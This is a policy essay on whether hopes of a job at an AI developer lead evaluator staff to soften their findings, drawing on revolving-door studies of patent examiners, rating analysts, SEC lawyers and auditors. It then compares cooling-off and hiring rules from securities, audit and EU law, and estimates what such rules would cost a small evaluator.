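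## Whether the prospect of a developer job softens findings

Access limits and redactions protect secrets, but they don't stop an evaluator from playing down a problem in the hope of a job at the developer. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens at AI evaluators. Studies of the same question among patent examiners, credit analysts, government lawyers and auditors have reached different conclusions.

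### What independence means

An evaluator is independent of a developer if the developer's interests do not influence what the evaluator examines, concludes or publishes. Influence over what it examines is the hardest to detect, because a test that nobody ran leaves no result to criticise. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, cite a warning from US government auditors that even the appearance of a conflict of interest could undermine confidence in the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

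Evaluator staff who hope for a job at a developer may judge it too leniently. If they move there, their former colleagues may be too ready to believe what they say on the developer's behalf. And if developers hire an evaluator's best people, its findings can get worse even if nobody is biased.

The fear that examiners will go easy on companies that might hire them seems like common sense. The former congressman Barney Frank said that criticising a company and then hoping it hires you "goes against what we know about human nature". Economists call this idea the *rent-seeking* hypothesis, or *capture*. It assumes that companies hire examiners for their contacts or as a reward for past favours.

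Companies may instead hire examiners for their expertise, which would give ambitious examiners a reason to be strict. Finding well-hidden problems both shows and builds skill. deHaan and colleagues call this the *human capital* hypothesis. It is plausible for AI, because developers want evaluators' testing skills. An examiner could also be rigorous in general and still do favours for one company, so evidence for one hypothesis does not rule out the other.

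### Favours for a future employer

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Many of its examiners leave after a few years for better-paid jobs at law firms that file patent applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not simply pick a favoured firm's strongest ones.

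Patent examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally approve about 67 of every 100 applications would approve 76 to 79 of those from the future employer. The lower estimate compares how the same examiner treated that firm and other firms, so it can't be explained by departing examiners being more generous to everyone.

Examiners might also have admired certain firms for good reasons, approved their applications and then joined them. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other firms in the same postal district as the future employer, where the examiner might easily have applied for a job, and found grant rates 6.2% to 11% higher there too. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely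 to end up working, while those who stayed at the patent office did not.

The favoured patents were also weaker. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that this doesn't require an explicit bargain, because a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern. An examiner can still show talent in a lenient decision. In their summary for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann compare this to an academic reviewer who identifies a paper's weaknesses in a sophisticated way and then dismisses them.

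Credit-rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and their analysts often go to work for companies they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, compared the ratings of departing analysts with those of benchmark agencies. The analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they changed jobs, but not those of other firms they covered. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation by Tabakovic and Wollmann's account. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (2019) reports that share analysts, too, were more optimistic than their peers about their future employers in the year before they changed jobs.

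*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019), a study of analysts at the rating agency Moody's, supports both hypotheses. Kempf followed 245 analysts and 24,406 ratings of securities backed by pools of loans, issued between 2000 and 2009. Of the analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves. Kempf measured accuracy by how much Moody's later had to correct each rating. A separate team made those corrections, so analysts could not protect their own record.

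More accurate analysts at Moody's were more likely to get jobs at banks. To test whether the prospect of a job also improved analysts' work, Kempf used events outside their control, such as sudden changes in banks' demand for staff. When the chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%. Optimism did not improve analysts' job prospects overall, but those who were optimistic about one bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank. ProMarket, describing her research, reports that analysts' accuracy on a future employer's securities began to decline in their last year at Moody's.

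### Lawyers who were tougher before they left

deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the period, 31% had left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally.

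SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defend clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a typical firm, the cases of those who joined a firm in the top quarter for such work had 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. But some results suggested favours, as enforcement was weaker on some measures among lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. The researchers found no systematic difference in how lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms handled cases.

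This evidence covers only cases the SEC has filed. A lawyer who wanted to do a firm a favour could do so earlier by not bringing the case. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised this objection in The New York Times and said his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. The researchers tried to check indirectly by looking at cases that the press covered heavily and the SEC could hardly have dropped, and found that outcomes were no softer. That is reassuring, but the check cannot cover cases the public never heard about.

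Broader studies of American regulators also disagree. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who later moved to industry took more enforcement actions than those who stayed, while ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) describes an analysis of regulatory burdens that largely supports the view that the prospect of an industry job makes regulators lenient. A literature review in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes that effects vary with the agency. The average result for regulators would therefore be weak evidence about AI evaluators even if the studies agreed.

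### Former colleagues on the other side

The best evidence on what happens after people have moved comes from accountancy, because companies often hire from the firm that audits them. Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, studied companies that employed a former partner of their current auditor as an officer or director. Accruals are the adjustments that turn cash flows into reported profit, and unusually large ones can be a sign that managers are manipulating the figures. Companies with a former partner had larger abnormal accruals. More of them than expected also just met analysts' profit forecasts, and fewer than expected just missed them.

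In *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms*, Lennox (2005) found that companies whose executives had worked for the auditor were more likely to receive a clean audit opinion. After a clean opinion, those executives were less likely to lose their jobs than executives without such ties, which suggests that companies valued the connection more when it seemed to have helped.

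An auditor might go easy on a former colleague out of trust or friendship, and the former colleague may also know how to get past the audit. At the drugstore chain Phar-Mor, senior managers were able to hide a fraud because they had worked for its auditor and knew what the auditors would look for. *That's What Friends Are For* (Bird, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the case but otherwise gives a more favorable picture of such ties.

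One study of more than 63,000 accounting staff at large American companies compared those who had worked for their employer's current auditor with those who had worked for a different one. A one-standard-deviation rise in the share of staff who were former employees of the current auditor cut the likelihood of a material misstatement by about a third. The benefit was clearest among junior staff, who know how an audit works and have little reason to mislead anyone. The link between the old auditor's former employees and better accounts disappeared when a company changed auditors, so the benefit probably doesn't come from auditors choosing to join well-run companies.

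Seniority doesn't explain everything. Companies with their auditor's former partners on the audit committee were 21% less likely to misstate their results, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big-Four Alumni*. An audit committee supervises the accounts, while a finance chief produces them and may be paid according to the profit they show. The former examiner's new role seems to matter as much as their connections.

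### When the best examiners leave

An evaluator with an honest staff could still get worse at finding problems if developers hire its best people. In Kempf's data, an analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average was 78% more likely to be hired by a prestigious bank. The earlier assumption was that an average member of an evaluator's staff has a one-in-eight chance of joining a developer each year. If better staff are 78% more likely to go, just over half of them would have joined developers after three years, compared with a third of average staff, ignoring other departures.

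Some people who leave oversight bodies for industry still do useful work. *Audit Firms Benefit From PCAOB Hires by Improving Audit Quality*, an article from the UNC Kenan-Flagler business school, covers research on 104 people who left the body that inspects American auditors for senior posts at large audit firms. It reports that the firms' audits improved. An evaluator's best tester might similarly prevent more harm inside a developer than outside it, but the public would then depend on the developer to act on what that person found.

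Rules against conflicts of interest can also drive good people away. After reforms of Wall Street analysts' work, the annual pay of top analysts fell to about a quarter of its 2000 peak by 2008, and many of the best left research altogether, according to research summarised by the Cato Institute.

### Which findings carry over to AI

AI evaluators differ from the people in these studies in who hires them and in how much say the companies they examine have in choosing them.

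| Examiners | Who hires them afterwards | Can the examined company choose its examiner? | Evidence of leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Law firms that file applications | No | Clear, towards future employers |
| SEC lawyers | Law firms that defend the accused | No | Little on average, in cases already filed |
| Rating analysts | Banks and companies they rate | Yes, it picks the agency | Modest, towards future employers |
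| Company auditors | The audited company | Yes | Softer audits after some senior hires |
| AI evaluators | The developers they test, or rivals | Largely, since access is voluntary | Nobody has measured it |

The SEC result probably applies least well to AI evaluators. A defence firm that hires a tough prosecutor gains a good lawyer, and a client, not the firm, paid any damages that lawyer once won. By contrast, a tough evaluator may have embarrassed the developer that is now hiring. But the hiring manager often runs a safety team, and may have welcomed a harsh report that helped to win an argument inside the company.

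Publication gives AI evaluators a reason to be rigorous, because any developer can read a published assessment, and good work on one company's model advertises a researcher to all the others. Patent examiners' decisions are less conspicuous, and supervisors tend to approve them without much scrutiny. But a published report covers only what its writers chose to pursue. An evaluator could favor a developer without falsifying a result, by leaving an awkward question until little time remained in the visit to investigate it.

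Kempf's results suggest that the number of employers matters too. Banks in general rewarded accuracy, while individual banks rewarded optimism about their own deals. An AI evaluator with thirty possible employers could safely annoy one of them. But there are only about half a dozen frontier developers, and perhaps two or three do the kind of research a particular evaluator wants to do, so the company under examination is quite likely to be the one they hope to join. An evaluator set on joining its rival would be tempted to be too harsh.

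Dependence on access puts pressure on everyone at an evaluator, including people who would never work for a developer. The nearest thing to an admission of softened findings in this field came from METR and Redwood over the Hugging Face incident, and it concerned outsiders' future access, not jobs. The SEC and the patent office can't lose access in this way, so studies of them probably understate the total pressure on an AI evaluator, even if they measure the effect of job prospects correctly.

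It is also unclear which findings a developer would welcome. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators have an incentive to produce dramatic results about what models can do, because the media and company founders like them. Developers can benefit too, since a report that a model is alarmingly good at planning or hacking also advertises its abilities. An evaluator trying to please a company might therefore exaggerate a model's abilities and understate the weakness of its safeguards. This makes how frightening a report sounds an unreliable measure of whether its findings were softened.

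Familiarity may do less harm in AI than in accounting, because most former evaluators have joined developers as researchers rather than executives. Korbak, for example, wanted METR to have more access after moving from an evaluator to OpenAI, as Bird and colleagues would expect of a junior alumnus. A former evaluator who ran a developer's safety department and had to defend its record would be closer to the former partners in Menon and Williams's study.

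Moves in the other direction matter too, since many evaluators' leaders came from developers. The SEC also hires people from industry to review companies' filings. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight* reports research suggesting that these reviewers' old loyalties can extend beyond direct ties, but weaken over several years as they adopt the regulator's norms. On that evidence, someone recently hired from a developer is a greater concern than a founder who left one years ago.

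### Alfour's case against the evaluators

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, thinks the evaluators' claim to independence is false. In *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, he says an independent evaluator would have to meet three conditions. Its culture should differ from the developers', or it will share their biases and test for the same failures. Its staff should not have too many friends at the developers. And evaluators and developers should not offer the same careers, or criticising a developer could harm the critic's prospects.

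He argues that METR, Apollo and the British institute fail all three. Besides the leaders who came from OpenAI and DeepMind, he mentions two Apollo founders who left for Goodfire and another employee who left for Google DeepMind. He adds that developers decide when evaluators get access and on what terms, and that insiders have told him they cannot criticise the companies publicly without losing that access. He also quotes METR's chief executive admitting that its early work, done under confidentiality agreements, did not amount to "meaningful oversight". Staff overlap is therefore only part of his case, and he accepts that a few senior people from industry can be an advantage.

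Several readers replied that the pool of experts is small, as it is for financial regulators. One thought critics should look at what evaluators have done or failed to do, and that evaluators' fear of losing access was a much better criticism than lists of their former employers. The reader argued that such lists lead to a chain of suspicion in which Apollo looks bad because its founders joined Goodfire, and Goodfire looks bad because its research might help to build stronger models.

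The sharpest exchange was over Alfour's remark that the head of safety at the American institute once lived with Anthropic's chief executive. Another reader objected that this was nine years earlier and was very weak evidence of favouritism. Alfour answered that weak evidence still counts, particularly when organisations hide or delay better evidence. A former head of Open Philanthropy, which was an early funder of Apollo, had lived in the same house and later joined Anthropic. Alfour thought such ties had made that move predictable.

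Employing people from developers is only weak evidence that an evaluator is soft if most rigorous evaluators do so too. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of soft evaluators and 80% of rigorous ones employ people from developers. Learning that a particular evaluator does so should then raise the probability that it is soft from 30% to only about 33%. If nearly everyone qualified has the same background, readers have to judge evaluators by their conduct.

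But this does not answer Alfour's complaint about the field as a whole. The small pool of experts explains why evaluators and developers share friends and assumptions, but those assumptions may still be wrong. If everyone who could check a claim learned the subject in the same few places, they may all overlook the same thing, and comparing evaluators' conduct would not reveal it. The remedy would be to recruit some staff from elsewhere, such as security testers and accident investigators who have never worked in AI.

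Evaluators' recent conduct has been mixed, but somewhat better than Alfour's account suggests. METR's October review gave a less favourable picture of Anthropic's models than the company's own public report did, and Apollo's head of research criticised OpenAI while his team still depended on it for access. Both examples concern organisations, though, and an outspoken organisation can still have a member who quietly drops a line of inquiry.

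### A study that could settle it

There are too few judgements of frontier AI developers to copy Tabakovic and Wollmann's method, which would otherwise be the natural choice. A researcher would record how severely each member of an evaluator's staff judged each developer, wait to see who joined which company, and check whether people had judged their future employers more leniently than other developers. The study would need roughly 310 independent judgements on each side of the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 67% to 77%. Evaluators publish a handful of reports a year, and teams write most of them.

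An experiment could test whether the prospect of a developer job softens findings. Evaluator staff already read many transcripts and judge whether a model misbehaved. An outside researcher could remove the developer's name from a random half of the transcripts and see whether staff gave lower misconduct scores when they knew whose model it was. If seven of METR's 25 technical staff later joined developers, each would need to have graded about 90 transcripts, a few days' work, to give 315 with names and 315 without. To test whether staff favoured one company, the researcher would need more transcripts from that company and would have to keep the results sealed until people had changed jobs.

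The experiment would work imperfectly, because an experienced reader can often guess a model from its style, and people behave better when they know they are being studied. It would also miss questions the evaluators never asked. Two evaluators could look for these by examining the same system separately, much as Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia compared an agency's ratings with those of other agencies. If one team repeatedly failed to pursue problems that the other found, and its members then went to work for the developer, that would be worth investigating.

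Evaluators could start, at almost no cost, by saving each draft finding before the developer comments on it and recording when any team member applies for a job at a developer or receives an offer. An outside panel could later grade the drafts and the published versions without knowing who wrote them. Developers would have to let the panel see confidential drafts, and they have a motive to agree, since evidence that findings were not softened would make a favourable assessment more valuable. The records would also help in the rarer case where the prospect of a job leads staff both to compromise their work and to leak confidential information. POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* reports that staff at the American audit regulator who were seeking jobs at the accounting firm KPMG gave KPMG the regulator's confidential plans for inspecting it.

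## Cooling-off periods and hiring restrictions

A *cooling-off period* is a fixed interval that must pass before a person who moves between an evaluator and a developer may take certain roles. It can reduce the temptation to soften findings, while saved drafts and records of job offers can help outsiders notice softened findings afterwards. The wait can also protect secrets, because much of what the person remembers loses value in that time.

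### How a cooling-off period differs from a non-compete

A non-compete is a worker's promise to an employer not to join a competitor for a set time. It protects the employer's business and usually covers almost any job at the competitor. A cooling-off period protects the people who rely on an examiner's judgement, such as investors or the public, so it often need only cover a few influential jobs. It can also restrict the examining organisation or the hiring company instead of the worker.

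This difference matters most in California. Suppose that Ruth, the imaginary evaluator employee who spent four months inside Developer A, now wants to run A's safety department. A contract that forbade her to take the job would almost certainly be void. But the evaluator could adopt a rule that it will not assess A for a year after A puts one of the evaluator's recent employees in charge of safety. Ruth could still take the job immediately. Developer A would have to decide whether it wants her in that job enough to lose the evaluator for that year, and it could avoid the problem by giving her a different job or waiting a few months. The rule may make Ruth a little less attractive to A, but it doesn't forbid her to take any job, so a court would have much less reason to strike it down.

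An evaluator could have trouble enforcing a developer's promise not to hire its staff. In *VL Systems v Unisen* (2007), a California appeal court refused to enforce a clause that barred a consultancy's client from hiring any of its employees for a year after their contract ended. The client had hired someone who never worked on its project. The court left open whether a narrower clause, covering only staff who had worked on the project, might be valid. Developers that agreed with one another not to hire evaluator staff would also risk an antitrust case. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued six technology companies, including Apple and Google, over promises not to cold-call one another's employees.

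A rule that disqualifies the evaluator is easier to abuse in AI than in accounting. A listed company must have an auditor, so losing one is inconvenient for it. Embedded evaluation is mostly voluntary, so a developer could get rid of a tough evaluator for a year by hiring one of its staff. The rule therefore works best where the law requires an audit and evaluators are hard to replace. Elsewhere, it would be safer for the evaluator to continue and for the developer to keep the new employee away from the assessment.

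Disqualification also does little to protect secrets. Developer A loses no secrets when it hires someone who has read its own records. A's fear is that Ruth will join Developer B, and if the evaluator lost its access to A whenever that happened, Ruth's former colleagues would be penalized while B benefited. Only B can decide what Ruth works on there. If the evaluator also works inside B, it could ask B, as a condition of its visits, to keep the evaluator's former staff off work like what they examined at A for some months.

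### The one-year rule for company auditors

The best-known rule of this kind is Section 206 of the U.S. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It forbids an accounting firm to audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, controller, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer or someone in an equivalent post worked for the firm and took part in auditing that company in the year before the audit began. The individual breaks no law by taking the job. Auditors of any rank can join a client in other posts, such as head of marketing, without triggering the ban.

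SEC regulations (2021) cover more posts, including company directors, the general counsel, the treasurer and anyone else who can influence the financial statements or the people who prepare them. A post at a subsidiary can also count if it affects the group's accounts, according to the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017). The regulations exempt people who spent ten hours or less on the audit, except its two most senior partners. They also make exceptions for emergencies and for people who end up at the client through a merger.

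The SEC counts the "one year" from the start of an audit cycle, not from the auditor's last day, so the wait can be much shorter or longer than a year. Suppose a company's financial year matches the calendar year and it files its annual report every 1 March. The next audit officially starts on 2 March. An auditor who last worked on the company's accounts on 28 February 2025 could become its finance chief ten months later, on 1 January 2026. An auditor who worked full-time on the next audit for just the week beginning 3 March 2025 would have to wait nearly 22 months, until 1 January 2027, for the audit firm to keep the client. An evaluator that continuously works inside a developer has no such cycle, so it would do better to count from the day a person last had access to the developer's records.

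Someone who moves from a client to its accounting firm faces no fixed waiting period, but must not take part in, or be in a position to influence, the audit of any period in which they worked for the client. The same rule would suit evaluators that hire from developers. A researcher who left Google DeepMind in June could assess a model that DeepMind began training in September, but not one the researcher had helped to build.

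The SEC also has rules for the period before a move, when patent examiners and rating analysts were found to favour their future employers. Firms that audit more than 500 listed companies must require partners and audit staff to report promptly any job negotiations with a client. The firm must then take the person off that client's audit at once and review the work they have done on it. The burden is small because the rules apply only to people already discussing a job with a client.

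An audit can suffer when a company hires one of its auditor's employees, even for a post the rules don't cover. *ET Section 101*, a standard of the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, suggests precautions. The audit firm should consider whether the new employee's knowledge of the audit plan makes the audit less effective, and check that the remaining auditors have enough experience and standing to challenge their former colleague. If the person took a key position within a year of leaving the firm and has a lot of contact with the auditors, someone should review the next audit to see whether the auditors were sceptical enough. An evaluator could take similar steps when one of its staff joins a developer, by writing new test scenarios and sending a senior person to the next interviews.

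### Rating analysts, officials and platform auditors

American rules let credit-rating analysts leave when they like, but require the agency to check some of their work afterwards. Under the U.S. Code, an agency must carry out a *look-back review* when a former analyst now works for a company whose debt the analyst helped to rate, or for a bank that sold it, and the rating dates from the analyst's last year or so at the agency. The agency must determine whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating and, if it did, promptly publish either a corrected rating or a confirmation that the old one was right. Under the SEC's *Policies, procedures, and internal controls* (2020), an agency that has done neither within 15 days of discovering the problem must put the rating on watch and tell the public why.

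Rating agencies must also report many of these moves to the SEC, which publishes the reports. The duty covers senior officers, analysts who worked on the new employer's ratings, and those analysts' supervisors, for up to five years after they leave the agency. It applies if the agency has rated the new employer in the previous 12 months.

Evaluators could copy both requirements without anyone's permission. If a METR employee joined Anthropic, METR could review that person's last year of work on the company and publish whether it still stood by the conclusions. If evaluators also reported each move, within a few years there would be a count of departures, which nobody has now. However, the reviewers would be judging their own organisation, and they could not easily spot a question that their former colleague had chosen not to ask.

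Section 207 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, limits what former American officials may do for a new employer but lets them take the job. Former executive-branch employees may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally and substantially. The limit lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility in their last year. Senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old department, and the most senior must wait two. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012), former senators may not lobby Congress for two years, and former House members and senior staff may not for one.

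A CAISI employee who negotiates the terms for testing OpenAI's models could join OpenAI the next day and help plan its dealings with CAISI, but could never speak for OpenAI to the government about that agreement. The law keeps former officials from using their friendships inside the government. It does not address whether an official treated OpenAI leniently before leaving, or protect a rival's secrets.

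Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditing organisation must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The article has no rule on individual auditors who change jobs, so it would not stop a platform from hiring the person who led its audit as soon as the report was finished.

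| Rule | Who carries the restriction | What it restricts | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compete | The worker | Almost any job at a competitor | As the contract provides |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 206 | The accounting firm | Auditing a company whose top finance posts include a recent member of the audit team | One year |
| Bank supervision | Some senior examiners | Paid work for a bank they supervised | One year |
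| Credit ratings | The rating agency | Nothing, but it must recheck the analyst's ratings | Looks back one year |
| Section 207 | The former official | Representing others before the government | One year, two years or for life |
| Digital Services Act | The auditing organisation | Selling the platform related services | 12 months before and after the audit |

The rule for bank examiners is the closest to what developers might want, because it bars individuals from taking certain jobs. It can do this because Congress wrote it into law.

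### Proposals and rules for AI

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditing organisations and developers, but they do not propose a length. They note that few people have the necessary expertise and that a long wait might exclude too many of them. In those cases, they suggest employing recent developer staff as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor who has no such ties. For instance, a former DeepMind engineer could check whether DeepMind's monitoring logs were complete, while someone else decided what the report concluded. Brundage and colleagues add that anyone who departs from the usual safeguards should justify this and disclose it prominently.

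The lead auditor might lead in name only, while a subcontractor does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rule. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

They treat shares in much the same way. A lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the developer, and everyone else on the audit should disclose theirs. Public registers could list both affiliations and stakes. The SEC is stricter with accountants. People on an audit and their immediate family may not own any of the client's shares, and anyone who inherits some must dispose of them within 30 days. Many AI researchers could not meet that deadline, because their shares are often in private companies and there may be no market in which to sell them quickly. An auditor with an ordinary pension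 may also indirectly own part of a developer through index funds. The SEC allows small holdings in diversified funds, and an AI rule could do the same.

The AEF-1 standard relies mainly on disclosure. It requires evaluators to reveal potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer, and bars payment that depends on the results. Disclosure takes evaluators almost no effort and excludes nobody, which helps in a field this small. But readers of a report cannot tell whether a disclosed tie made any difference, and because of the gaps Bak-Coleman found in the employment check, a pending job offer might not be disclosed at all.

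Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, consider a cooling-off period before evaluators join a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. They think this would protect secrets as well as independence. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions, embedded evaluators could in some respects pose less risk to intellectual property than a developer's own employees, who may be able to go straight to a rival. That is plausible in London, where courts enforce reasonable waiting periods. In California, neither group can easily be made to wait, so evaluators would have this advantage only if a statute created it.

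According to the paper, waiting periods limit people's careers and could make it harder to recruit evaluators. Rotating staff between developers would stop them from growing too close to one company, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. Charnock and colleagues conclude that proportionate disclosure and management of conflicts are likely to be particularly important. Where an evaluator has too few people to rotate, they suggest that non-embedded colleagues periodically review the findings.

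Evaluators and developers have adopted a few of these measures piecemeal. For example, Anthropic prefers evaluators who own none of its shares, Christiano has recused himself at CAISI, and OpenAI's protocols for embedded work include cool-off periods. No evaluator appears to have published how long its staff must wait before joining a developer, or what happens to their work once they start discussing a job with one.

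Legislators have begun to require outside scrutiny without dealing with staff moves. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to use adequately qualified, independent external evaluators, but it sets no waiting period for the evaluators' staff. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. A rule like section 206 would fit most easily into the Illinois law, because a developer that disqualified its auditor by hiring from it would have to find another. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but it does not require an outside audit.

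### How long a wait should last

The right length depends on how fast secrets age and how long loyalties last, and the evidence suggests that loyalties last much longer.

If a developer's insiders are *L* months ahead of everyone else, a rival that has to wait *w* months to learn what they know now gains at most *L* − *w* months. With the lead of two and a half months that Buck estimated, a six-month wait would leave the rival with no gain. With a ten-month lead, as OpenAI had with its first reasoning model, the rival could still gain four months. At the pace at which algorithms improved between 2012 and 2023, those four months would let a rival that learned everything use about 29% less computing power, compared with 58% less if it had learned everything immediately. A one-year wait would outlast either lead. Some secrets last longer, such as knowledge of a failed approach that nobody else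 has tried, but a two-year wait would protect little more than a one-year wait.

Loyalty between former colleagues can outlast a cooling-off period. *Auditor's Move to Client Company Can Erode Independence* (Iacone, 2018) reports a Simon Fraser University study which found that auditors were more likely to side with a client whose chief financial officer was a former colleague. The effect was present even two years after the move, twice the period that Sarbanes-Oxley requires. Because this bias affects the people who stayed behind, making the person who left wait before taking a job would be an expensive way to address it. An AI developer can instead keep its new hire out of dealings with the evaluator they left.

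A cooling-off period is also only a limited check on an evaluator's incentive to favor a company they hope to join. A job that lasts for years is still worth having after a six-month delay, so an evaluator who wanted one would still have a reason to please the developer. Taking evaluators off an assessment as soon as they discuss a job with the developer, and rechecking their recent work, addresses that motive more directly.

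It therefore makes sense to set a short limit on certain work at a rival and a longer one on certain roles at the company examined. Ruth might stay off B's reinforcement-learning team for six months to a year after her last day inside A. If she joined A, she could start any research job at once, but for two or three years she would not answer the evaluator's questions or sign A's risk reports. A company with thousands of employees could easily find someone else for those two tasks.

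### A ten-person evaluator

Even a short cooling-off period can burden a very small organisation. Suppose an evaluator assesses four developers and employs ten people at $400,000 each, about the middle of the range METR advertised in March 2026. Two employees leave each year, evenly spaced, and the evaluator replaces them. Everyone who leaves joins one of the four developers, chosen at random. These assumptions are deliberately severe, since some leavers would go elsewhere.

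| | Six-month rule | Two-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| Former staff waiting at any time | 1 | 4 |
| Yearly cost if the evaluator pays them to wait | $400,000 (10% of salaries) | $1.6 million (40%) |
| Developers it can assess, if any hire disqualifies it | 3 of 4 | 1.3 of 4 on average |
| Staff recused from a former employer, if all recruits come from developers | 1 | 4 |

If the wait were unpaid, staff would bear the cost instead. With two of ten leaving each year, people stay five years on average. Someone who then waited two years without work would lose $800,000, or $160,000 for each year at the evaluator. The evaluator would have to raise pay by the same 40% to make up for that. This is an upper limit, because many people would find other work while they waited, perhaps at a university or another evaluator. But candidates would still consider the possible loss before accepting the job.

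If any hire disqualified the evaluator, the two-year rule would nearly shut it down. Four people would have left in the previous two years, and the chance that none of them had joined a particular developer would be (3/4)<sup>4</sup>, or 32%. There would be a 9% chance that one had joined each of the four developers, leaving the evaluator with none to assess. If only one of the two leavers each year went to a developer, the evaluator could still assess an average of 3.5 developers under the six-month rule and 2.25 under the two-year rule.

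Section 206 avoids most of this because it covers only senior posts. If one hire in ten became a developer's head of safety or took a similar post, a two-year disqualification would, on average, bar the evaluator from only about 0.4 of the four developers at any time. Recusing new recruits from evaluating their former employers would be less restrictive still. Under the two-year rule, each developer would on average have one former employee among the evaluator's ten staff, and the other nine could evaluate it.

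The ten-person evaluator would struggle more with rotation. The SEC makes a company's lead audit partner step aside after five years and stay away for another five. It exempts firms with fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners if the PCAOB reviews each affected audit at least once every three years. AI has no such regulator yet, though Brundage and colleagues propose one. Until one exists, a second evaluator could do the review, but the developer would have to show its confidential records to more people who might one day work for a rival.
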